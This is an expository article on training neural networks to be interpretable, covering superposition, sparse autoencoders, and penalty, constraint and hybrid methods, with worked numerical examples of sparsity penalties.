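# Training neural networks to be interpretable: penalties, architectural constraints and hybrid methods

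## What it means to train a network to be interpretable

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A person can read all of those numbers and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to describe the inside of a network in terms a person can follow. Most of its methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a network that was trained without regard to explanation. Training-time interpretability changes the network's training or design to make its internals easier to understand. Researchers add a penalty to the training objective, restrict the network's structure, or combine the two.

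### Neurons, loss and the parts of a transformer

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, and each neuron in the layer produces one number in that output. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

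Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how poor the network's outputs are on examples, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text. Ordinary losses of this kind depend only on outputs, so two networks that give identical outputs have the same loss, even if one is much more orderly inside than the other.

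Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and every later layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers exchange information only through it. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, for example from a subject to a verb six words later. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token separately, and they contain the units that researchers usually mean by a transformer's "neurons". In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, one round of the two is

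$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, and the entries of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$ are the neurons' activations.

The equations leave out LayerNorm, which keeps a vector's numbers in a workable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole vector by ten or by a tenth doesn't change LayerNorm's output. This is a problem for methods that try to suppress unwanted activations by making them small.

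The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that read from and write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers and those in later layers each outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

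A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. If every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one feature, interpreting a network would mostly mean labelling its neurons. Some neurons come close, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves, a handful of which researchers have checked in great detail. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

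The usual explanation is superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to analyse almost completely. The network squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

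Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction.

Suppose three features, A, B and C, share only two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The bias is zero.

| Active features | Point in the plane | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU | Squared error |
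|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the other two read −0.5 and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the three features can be reconstructed perfectly from two numbers. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. The second coordinate of the plane, inspected by itself as one might inspect a neuron, is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A. Rotating the triangle cannot give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes.

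Whether the triangle reduces error depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and always at strength 1. The triangle's average squared error is then $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. The alternative gives A and B an axis each, drops C, and always guesses C's average value, which gives an error of $p - p^2$. When features are active half the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$. At $p = 0.01$, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, roughly 65 times as much. Most features in real data are rare. For example, most tokens are not part of a clause about music, and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head.

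The toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues derives the general version. For inputs with a single feature active at full strength, the loss splits into two sums,

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of their own. The second is the price of overlap, and the ReLU makes negative overlaps free. A slightly negative bias extends the same discount to small positive ones. In a network without the ReLU, negative overlaps cost as much as positive ones, and superposition never pays. The rarer the features, the more these single-feature inputs dominate the total loss.

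Gradient descent alone finds these solutions. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the trained network kept only the two most important when features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the 80% case partial representation, because some features are still missing, and the 90% case full representation. In smaller networks, with two features and one dimension, the switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

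With more dimensions, vectors in superposition can overlap even less. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the known result that among $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by $\sqrt{(\nu-m)/(m(\nu-1))}$ or more. This lower bound is exactly 0.5 for three vectors in a plane, the figure in the worked example, and about 0.016 for a very large number of vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

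They also looked for superposition in real language models, using four open model families ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature, they found that the average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, as geometry predicts for tightly packed vectors. In toy networks of equal width, where they could control the amount of superposition, more superposition led to lower loss. They therefore advise model designers to encourage superposition, whereas most training-time interpretability methods try to reduce it. If they are right, methods that suppress superposition should lose some performance or need extra compute. The evidence from real models is narrow, because it concerns only the final matrix that turns the stream into token predictions, and tokens are the one kind of feature that can be counted in advance.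 It is much weaker evidence about abstract features in the middle of the network.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that they can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. In Cammarata's rival account, which motivates *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalize across related patterns, so some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs may have a theme that nobody has spotted yet. If a shortage of neurons is the whole cause of polysemanticity, adding neurons or making features rarer should make neurons easier to interpret, but they may stay hard to interpret if it is only part of the cause.

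### Why single neurons are candidates for meaning

In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a feature to sit on a single coordinate. If we rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so the individual coordinates have no special significance.

MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture singles out one set of axes, the neurons, and gives features some incentive to line up with them. Superposition pushes the other way, and *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) argues that it outweighs this incentive whenever the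 gain from packing in more features is large enough.

Individual neurons may be better units for interpreting language models than earlier comparisons suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the circuit, or part of the network, that handles subject–verb agreement. They ranked units by their estimated effect on choices such as "is" versus "are", kept the top ones, and set all others to their average activation. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse partly because they used the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix, where the basis is no longer privileged. Circuits built from those outputs were about a hundred times larger.

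So the neurons of an ordinary model are better units of analysis than many researchers had assumed. But the result does not show that each of the 200 neurons is monosemantic. The test sentences came from four simple templates, and a neuron that helps pick a plural verb in those sentences may do something unrelated in other text.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known post-hoc response to superposition gives up on neurons and looks for the overlapping directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activations of a trained model as a sum of a few learned directions. It takes an activation vector $h$, computes a much longer list of coefficients $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. In the standard version its training loss is

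$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the L1 measure of sparsity, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Researchers would prefer to limit L0, the number of nonzero entries, but almost any small change to the weights leaves L0 unchanged, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Some later versions use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. For the single-feature points in the worked example, a good solution would have three coefficients, one for each corner of the triangle, even though the data have only two dimensions.

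SAEs have recovered very large numbers of features that people can name, many of them far more monosemantic than neurons. Barez and colleagues also catalogue their failures. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the directions never or almost never activate. A general feature such as "starts with S" can fail to fire on the word "short" because a more specific direction has absorbed that case. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, which makes it hard to believe that either has found *the* features of the model. The reconstruction is never exact, so an SAE always leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

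### Where post-hoc ends and training-time begins

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic, meaning that interpretability is built into the model, if its interpretable parts are causally necessary. These parts must lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. An SAE fails this test because the model computes its answer from $h$ and would give the same answer if somebody deleted the SAE. A researcher can replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat h$, but the altered model only approximates the original. The concern here is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

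Being on the path of computation is necessary for training-time interpretability but does not guarantee it. Every neuron in an ordinary transformer is on that path, and the experiments of Arora and colleagues worked by changing neurons and watching the output, but nothing in such a model's design or training is meant to make those neurons readable. Some designs meet the requirement only in part. They send most of the computation through readable components and the rest through a side channel that helps preserve performance. Gao and colleagues count these designs as intrinsic but grant that they give up some fidelity. A user who changes a readable component in such a model cannot rule out that the side channel carries the same information.

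### What "readable" could mean

A loss function can't compute whether a person would understand a network, so training methods aim for properties that stand in for understandability. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay by hisku, names four: sparsity, disentanglement, linearity and modularity. A network can have any of these properties even if nobody understands it.

Sparsity means that only a few units are active for any one input. This makes it easier to trace a behaviour to its source, but a neuron that rarely fires can still respond sometimes to cats and sometimes to cars. Superposition, in which features share neurons, causes little interference when those features are rare. A neuron that fires for only one kind of token may also not help explain the network if that kind is arbitrary.

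Disentanglement means that separate factors of variation, such as the shape and colour of an object, occupy separate dimensions, so that one can vary while the other stays fixed. A mathematically clean separation may not match the factors a person would choose, and Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that the right separation cannot be learned from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions.

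Linearity means that a linear readout, or probe, can recover a feature from the activations. It has the best empirical support of the four, since many human concepts are already linear in ordinary language models. But linear features can still be in superposition, as A, B and C are in the worked example, even though each has its own direction. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

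Modularity means that different parts of the network handle different sub-tasks, which lets a researcher study one part at a time. hisku considers it the least precisely defined of the four, with no agreed way to measure it. If a model routes each input to one of several specialist sub-networks, researchers can see which one handled a given input, but the neurons inside it may be as polysemantic as those of any other MLP layer.

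## How penalties, constraints and hybrids differ

Researchers can train a network using a measurable proxy for interpretability, such as the number of neurons active on each input. They can either penalize high counts or constrain the network so that high counts are impossible. The choice affects what anyone can claim about the trained network.

### Definitions and the removal test

Let $\theta$ stand for all of a network's weights and $L(\theta)$ for its task loss. Let $\Omega(\theta)$ be a measure of opacity, a number that is higher when the network is harder to read by the chosen standard. A penalty method solves

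$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

over every network the architecture allows. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. Raising it makes opacity more expensive, but no network is off limits. A constraint method leaves the loss alone and narrows the search to a restricted set of networks, $C$:

$$\min_{\theta\in C}\; L(\theta)$$

The set might contain every network with $\Omega(\theta)\le\varepsilon$ for a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. It might instead contain every network of a certain form, such as those whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input.

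A hybrid minimizes $L(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$ over $C$. Most constrained networks also fit this formula, because they train with some added term, usually weight decay, an L2 penalty (on the sum of squares) that keeps weights small. The removal test is stricter. It counts a method as a hybrid only if removing the structure alone would defeat the claim to interpretability, and removing the added loss alone would too. For example, a bird classifier is a hybrid if it has to decide through a layer of units named "red wings", "hooked beak" and so on, and an extra loss trains each unit to match human labels. Without the extra loss, the units could carry any information under those names, and without the restriction, the classifier could ignore them. A network with a TopK rule and weight decay is not a hybrid, because at most $k$ neurons fire with or without weight decay.

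An architectural constraint is part of the computation itself, so no setting of the weights can break it. Designers can also enforce a constraint by moving the weights back inside the limit after every training step. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by zeroing all but the largest weights. Their method is a borderline case because the finished model meets the limit exactly, although its architecture would permit dense matrices.

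The Lagrangian method, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use to argue for constraints in deep learning, looks much more like a penalty. Its coefficient changes during training:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(\Omega(\theta_t)-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The penalty coefficient rises while the network exceeds the limit and falls while the network is below it. If the step size $\eta$ is zero, the coefficient stays constant and the method is an ordinary penalty.

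### When a price and a limit give the same answer

A penalty and a constraint can lead to the same solution. For example, a task loss of $(w-3)^2/2$ on a single weight $w$ is lowest at $w=3$. Adding the L1 penalty $|w|$ moves the minimum to $w=2$, because the slope of the total for positive $w$ is $(w-3)+1$, which is zero there. Requiring $|w|\le 2$ instead also gives $w=2$, the permitted value closest to 3. More generally, a penalty of $\lambda|w|$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 3 gives $w=3-\lambda$, so every limit on $|w|$ between 0 and 3 has a matching coefficient.

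The penalty and the limit match only for one task at a time. If new data change the loss to $(w-5)^2/2$, the same penalty gives $w=4$, while the same limit still gives $w=2$. The penalty coefficient sets how much the loss must fall to justify each extra unit of opacity, so the amount of opacity depends on the task. A limit caps that amount regardless of the effect on performance.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) develops the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, both as a penalty and as a constraint. Suppose the task alone would set two weights to 3 and 0.5. An L1 penalty with $\lambda=1$ moves them to 2 and exactly 0, and so does the constraint $|w_1|+|w_2|\le 2$. The smaller weight becomes zero because the penalty's slope stays at 1 however small the weight gets, which outweighs the task's pull of 0.5 near zero. The L2 penalty $(w_1^2+w_2^2)/2$ gives 1.5 and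 0.25 instead, because its slope shrinks with the weight and so doesn't push either weight all the way to zero.

Ramirez and colleagues prove a general result for convex problems, where, roughly, the loss and the measure of opacity are each shaped like a single bowl, with no separate valleys. Under standard conditions, a solution to the constrained problem also solves the penalized one if the penalty has the right coefficient.

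### A change of structure that works as a penalty

The line between changing the loss and changing the network can also blur. Replace $w$ with a product of two weights, $w=uv$, and put the L2 penalty $(u^2+v^2)/2$ on the factors. Many pairs have the same product but different costs. For $w=2$, the pair 4 and 0.5 costs 8.125, the pair 2 and 1 costs 2.5, and using $\sqrt2$ twice costs 2. Since $(|u|-|v|)^2$ can't be negative,

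$$\frac{u^2+v^2}{2}\;\ge\;|uv|=|w|$$

with equality when $|u|=|v|$. The minimum always uses the cheapest pair, so an L2 penalty on the factors amounts to an L1 penalty on $w$. With the task loss $(w-3)^2/2$, the factored version gives $w=2$. The same L2 penalty on an unfactored weight gives 1.5.

*Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (Hoff, 2016) proved that the L1 problem and the factored problem have the same lowest value, and that every local minimum of the factored problem gives a local minimum of the L1 problem. *spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) also proved the converse, so the local minima match even for the non-convex losses of neural networks.

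Factoring the weights is useful in practice because the slope of $|w|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to step back and forth over that point. In Ziyin and Wang's lasso experiment, ordinary gradient descent on the L1 penalty never reached a sparse solution, while the factored version matched the exact solution at every level of sparsity. They also factored all the weights of an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and could then delete all but one weight in 500 while keeping accuracy above 90%, compared with about 93% for the standard model.

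*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber et al., 2025) showed that splitting each weight into $D$ factors and applying a suitably scaled L2 penalty to them is equivalent to penalizing the sum of $|w|^{2/D}$. With three factors, the exponent is $2/3$, so the penalty is 4 for one weight of 8 and 8 for eight weights of 1, whereas the L1 penalty is 8 in both cases. As $D$ grows, the penalty approaches a count of the nonzero weights.

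Factoring doesn't restrict what the network can compute, since any $w$ is a product of some $u$ and $v$. But if the claim is that the network will be sparse, the factored version passes the removal test for a hybrid, because the L2 penalty alone leaves small weights in place and the factors alone add nothing to the objective that favours zeros. So a pure penalty method and a hybrid can have exactly the same minima. The labels "penalty", "constraint" and "hybrid" describe how a method is built, and methods with different labels may solve the same problem.

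Ordinary networks already contain products of this kind. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. By the same arithmetic as for $u$ and $v$, weight decay on both sets of weights acts like an L1 penalty on the strength of the whole neuron, and can push weak neurons to zero. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) extends this to any loss that is unchanged by a mirror reflection of the weights, such as swapping $u$ and $v$. Every such symmetry, combined with weight decay, has an L1 equivalent. Rescaling symmetry leads to sparsity, and rotation symmetry leads to matrices that use few independent directions. What a generic penalty like weight decay penalizes therefore depends partly on the architecture.

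### Where the equivalence fails

The losses of deep networks are not convex, so a given limit may have no matching penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example. Let $x$ be an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, let the task loss be $\cos x$, and treat $\sin x$ as the opacity. If opacity may not exceed 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees. A penalty method minimizes $\cos x + c\sin x$, and no fixed $c$ puts the minimum at 30 degrees. For every $c$ below 1 the minimum is at 90 degrees, where opacity is 1, and for every $c$ above 1 it is at 0 degrees, where opacity is 0. At $c=1$ the sum is 1 at both 0 and 90 degrees and 1.37 at 30 degrees.

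In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with learned gates that switch groups of weights on or off. When they penalized the number of open gates, more than 80% stayed open across several orders of magnitude of the penalty coefficient, and then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. When they used a constraint instead, training reliably reached the share they had specified. A finer search might find a penalty coefficient that leaves 60% of the gates open, but it could take many training runs. In another classification task, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs to bring a penalized network within one percentage point of a 50% target.

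With L0 penalties, the gaps between reachable levels are easier to see. Suppose a model has to predict the difference between two nearly equal inputs. Either input is of little use without the other, so the error falls slowly with the first nonzero weight and sharply with the second. With made-up numbers:

| Nonzero weights | Lowest error | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
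| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 |

The penalized optimum drops from two nonzero weights to none at $\lambda=4.5$, so no coefficient selects the best one-weight model. A constraint that allows at most one nonzero weight does select it. *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm* shows that, for linear models, the coefficient's range divides into intervals that each match one level of sparsity, and that some levels may have no interval. Replacing L0 with L1 makes the penalty easier to optimize but also shrinks the weights that remain. In the one-weight example, L1 shrank a useful weight from 3 to 2, whereas an L0 penalty would have left it at 3 or removed it.

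Rescaling causes a different failure when a penalty covers only one factor of a product. If a network uses the product $uv$ but the penalty is $|u|$ alone, dividing $u$ by 10 and multiplying $v$ by 10 cuts the penalty by 90% without changing what the network computes. Repeating this step brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Penalties on the size of activations have the same weakness, since later weights can grow to compensate for smaller activations. Rescaling can also satisfy a limit such as $|u|\le 2$ without changing the network's output. Limits on the number of nonzero values are more robust, because rescaling never turns a nonzero number into zero.

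Even if two problems have identical minima, training may reach different ones. Kolb and colleagues found that the usual random starting weights consistently failed for networks with more than two factors per weight, because the product of several small random numbers is almost always close to zero. The learning rate mattered too. At a low rate, one factored network generalized as well as a network with 99.4% of its weights at zero, but did not become sparse.

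A constraint has the advantage of setting a level that anyone can check. Ramirez and colleagues object that under a penalty, a developer can relax a requirement by lowering $\lambda$, which looks like routine tuning. They object only when the requirement is non-negotiable, and accept penalties for soft preferences. Interpretability could be a soft preference for an engineer who wants easier debugging and can trade some of it for accuracy, but it is non-negotiable for someone whose safety case depends on inspecting the network. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data. This can happen with a learned limit on average activity, but not with an architectural rule like TopK, which holds on every input. In both cases the guarantee covers only $\Omega$, not whether people can understand the network.

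### What each approach assumes

Researchers who use penalties assume that understandable solutions lie close to the ones ordinary training finds, so that some added pressure is enough to reach them. Penalties are attractive because they are flexible. Researchers can strengthen them gradually, apply them to selected layers, or let the network incur a larger penalty where opacity helps most. But hisku worries that this flexibility might let a network satisfy the penalty on easy inputs and handle difficult ones with whatever representation is most efficient. Average opacity would then look low while the computations that most need explaining remained obscure.

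Designers who use constraints expect that penalties will not be enough, because training will exploit any opaque solution that remains available. They therefore try to remove those solutions in advance. They may remove good solutions as well, and hisku points out that this may become clear only after training. Constraints are most convincing when designers already know something about the structure of the problem. For example, a sum of one-input functions suits a task in which the inputs contribute separately, but fails when they matter only in combination.

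Methods that use labels also rest on the assumption that meaning has to come from people. Neither sparsity nor a tidy structure ensures that a network learns the distinctions a doctor or a birdwatcher would recognize, so researchers supply the concepts themselves. This makes the units easy to name, but Gao and colleagues note that a layer limited to predefined concepts may discard information the task needs. Some designers add a side channel to keep that information.

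A rival view holds that ordinary training already produces enough structure, and that researchers mainly need better tools to find it. One argument for this view is the convergent representations hypothesis, which hisku describes. According to this hypothesis, if human concepts reflect real regularities in the world, a capable network may learn the same concepts because they are useful for prediction. Researchers have found linear features and small neuron circuits in ordinary language models, which offers some support. If this view is right, penalties and constraints bring drawbacks while producing structure that would mostly be there without them.

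There is evidence against it at the level of single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) zeroed one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech". To test a rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance there, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%.

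In two models with the same architecture, 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights passed the test reliably, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. The figures were 15% for a sparse model trained on code and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, though those two also differ in their training data. So ordinary training does not seem to produce readable weights. But people who think it produces readable parts usually mean neurons or directions, not weights, and most of the nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models.

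### How published classifications sort the same methods

Surveys of this field divide it up in ways that only partly match the split between penalties, constraints and hybrids. Self-explaining neural networks (SENN), which Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, are a useful test because they sit on a border. A SENN computes its output as a weighted sum of features, with weights that depend on the input:

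$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,x_i$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ is supposed to show how much feature $i$ matters for this particular input, but the structure alone cannot ensure that. The function $f(x)=x_1x_2$ fits the form with $\alpha_1=x_2$ and $\alpha_2=0$, which gives the second feature no importance even though changing it changes the output. SENN therefore adds a penalty that keeps each coefficient close to the output's sensitivity to its feature. SENN is a hybrid by the removal test, because there are no coefficients to read without the weighted sum and they can be misleading without the penalty.

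hisku's essay has two categories, or levers: architectural constraints and training objectives. SENN uses both. The essay allows for combinations but has no test for whether a method needs both parts, so it would put SENN alongside a network that merely happens to train with weight decay. Its strength is that it shows where a designer intervened.

The five design principles of Gao and colleagues are functional transparency, concept alignment, representational decomposability, explicit modularization and latent sparsity induction. They place SENN under functional transparency, together with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which replace a network's fixed nonlinearities with learned curves of one input each. Both methods aim for computation that people can read as mathematics, but grouping them obscures the fact that a KAN's curves are there by construction, while the meaning of SENN's coefficients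 depends on how well training satisfied a penalty. The sparsity category also mixes penalties on the number of connections with hard limits.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether the explanation is an attribution, function, concept, prototype or rule. SENN falls under attribution, because it gives each feature a score, and KANs fall under function. Of the three schemes, this one is the most helpful for readers who know what kind of explanation they want. But the survey writes all the conditions on attribution scores as constraint sets. SENN's condition is $\alpha(x)\approx\nabla_x f(x)$, the lasso's is $\lVert\alpha(x)\rVert_1\le\lambda$, and a rule that selects features one by one requires exactly $K$ of them. This notation makes the conditions look equally strict, and only the "$\approx$" shows that SENN can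 violate its condition, which incurs a penalty.

The table adds two more methods. CB-LLM is a language model with a layer of labelled concepts and a side channel. Its training includes a term that discourages the side channel from carrying concept information. For methods not discussed in the paper that introduced a scheme, the table applies that paper's definitions.

| Method | hisku | Gao and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Removal test |
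|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | both levers | functional transparency | attribution | hybrid |
| KAN | architecture | functional transparency | function | constraint |
| CB-LLM | both levers | concept alignment | concept | hybrid |
| Weight-sparse transformer | architecture | latent sparsity | no clear place | constraint |

The scheme of Ji and colleagues covers models that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Weight-sparse transformers don't fit it because they produce only the prediction, and a researcher still has to find the circuit.

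*Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction closer to the one between penalties and architecture. It calls interpretability weak if the interpretable component affects the output only indirectly, for instance through the training loss, and strong if the component helps to produce the output directly. SENN is strong by that definition because its coefficients produce the answer. But the coefficients in the $x_1x_2$ example also produce the answer, and they are misleading.

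Classifying methods as penalties, constraints or hybrids does not capture the form of the explanation. KANs and weight-sparse transformers are both constraint methods, but people study a KAN by looking at curves and a weight-sparse transformer by tracing connections between neurons.

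## Penalties on neuron activity

Training already computes every neuron's activation, so researchers can penalize unwanted patterns of activity without using labels or changing the architecture. They have mostly penalized high total activity, correlation between neurons and, in autoencoders, any statistical dependence between units. Most of these ideas predate large language models, and the best-known experiments with these penalties date from 2018 to 2024.

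### The L1 penalty on activations

Let $a_{ib}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on input $b$. For a layer of $n$ neurons and a batch of $B$ inputs, the L1 penalty is the average total activity:

$$\Omega_{L1}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_{ib}|$$

Computing the penalty takes one addition per activation, which is negligible next to the rest of training. While a ReLU neuron is active, the penalty acts on its activation as L1 acts on a weight, pushing weak activations to zero and shrinking useful ones. When the activation is zero, neither the penalty nor the task gives the neuron a gradient, because the ReLU is flat there. A neuron that outputs zero on every input is dead, since its own gradient is always zero and can't reactivate it.

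*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracked dead neurons in language models trained with this penalty. Sparsity settled after about 1,000 steps, or roughly a billion tokens. At the recommended coefficient, $2\times10^{-5}$, more than 30% of neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties increased that share. This did no evident harm to performance, but it is a worse sign for interpretability, because a shortage of neurons is one reason features share them.

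A high share of zero activations doesn't show that a penalty achieved much, since a layer with 90% zeros under an L1 penalty might have had nearly as many without one. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the share of zeros in two language models that use squared ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter model with a standard training recipe, it rose from about 50% to 82%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 93%.

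With other activation functions, L1 may produce few zeros. SiLU, the smooth function in Llama models, outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero, so L1 can shrink its outputs without making more of them zero. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), L1 alone did not give significant sparsity, and it reduced performance more than L1 combined with a training phase called model casting. Adding L1 to SiLU outputs before that phase made the final network less sparse.

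Researchers also apply L1 penalties to parts they add to a network. *FactorEngram* (2026) gives a language model a memory for short word sequences and represents each retrieved entry as a combination of learned vectors, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The memory and the language model train together, and nobody assigns the vectors a meaning in advance.

### How a network can satisfy L1 without sparsity

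Suppose a later neuron receives two activations, 4 and 2, each with a weight of 1. Its total input is 6, and the L1 penalty on the activations is also 6. If training divides both activations by ten and multiplies both weights by ten, the total input is still 6 and both earlier neurons are still active, but the penalty falls to 0.6. Even with the weights fixed at 1, the L1 penalty doesn't favor one active neuron over two, since activations of 6 and 0 give the same total input and the same penalty.

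Weight decay limits the rescaling by penalizing large weights. The total penalty in the table is the L1 penalty plus half the sum of the squared outgoing weights, with both coefficients set to 1.

| Activations | Weights | L1 penalty | Weight decay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 10, 10 | 0.6 | 100 | 100.6 |
| 2.52, 1.59 | 1.59, 1.26 | 4.11 | 2.05 | 6.16 |
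| 3.30, 0 | 1.82, 0 | 3.30 | 1.65 | 4.95 |

Every row produces 6. The last two rows use the scales that minimise the combined penalty for two neurons and for one, and the penalty is now lower for one neuron. In general, a neuron that contributes $c$ to the sum has a minimum penalty of $1.5\,c^{2/3}$, with the same exponent that Kolb and colleagues derived for weights split into three factors. Adding weight decay to L1 therefore favours concentrating activity in fewer neurons. How well weight decay keeps activations from shrinking depends on its coefficient relative to that of L1. If weight decay is a thousand times weaker, the activations that minimise the combined penalty are ten times smaller.

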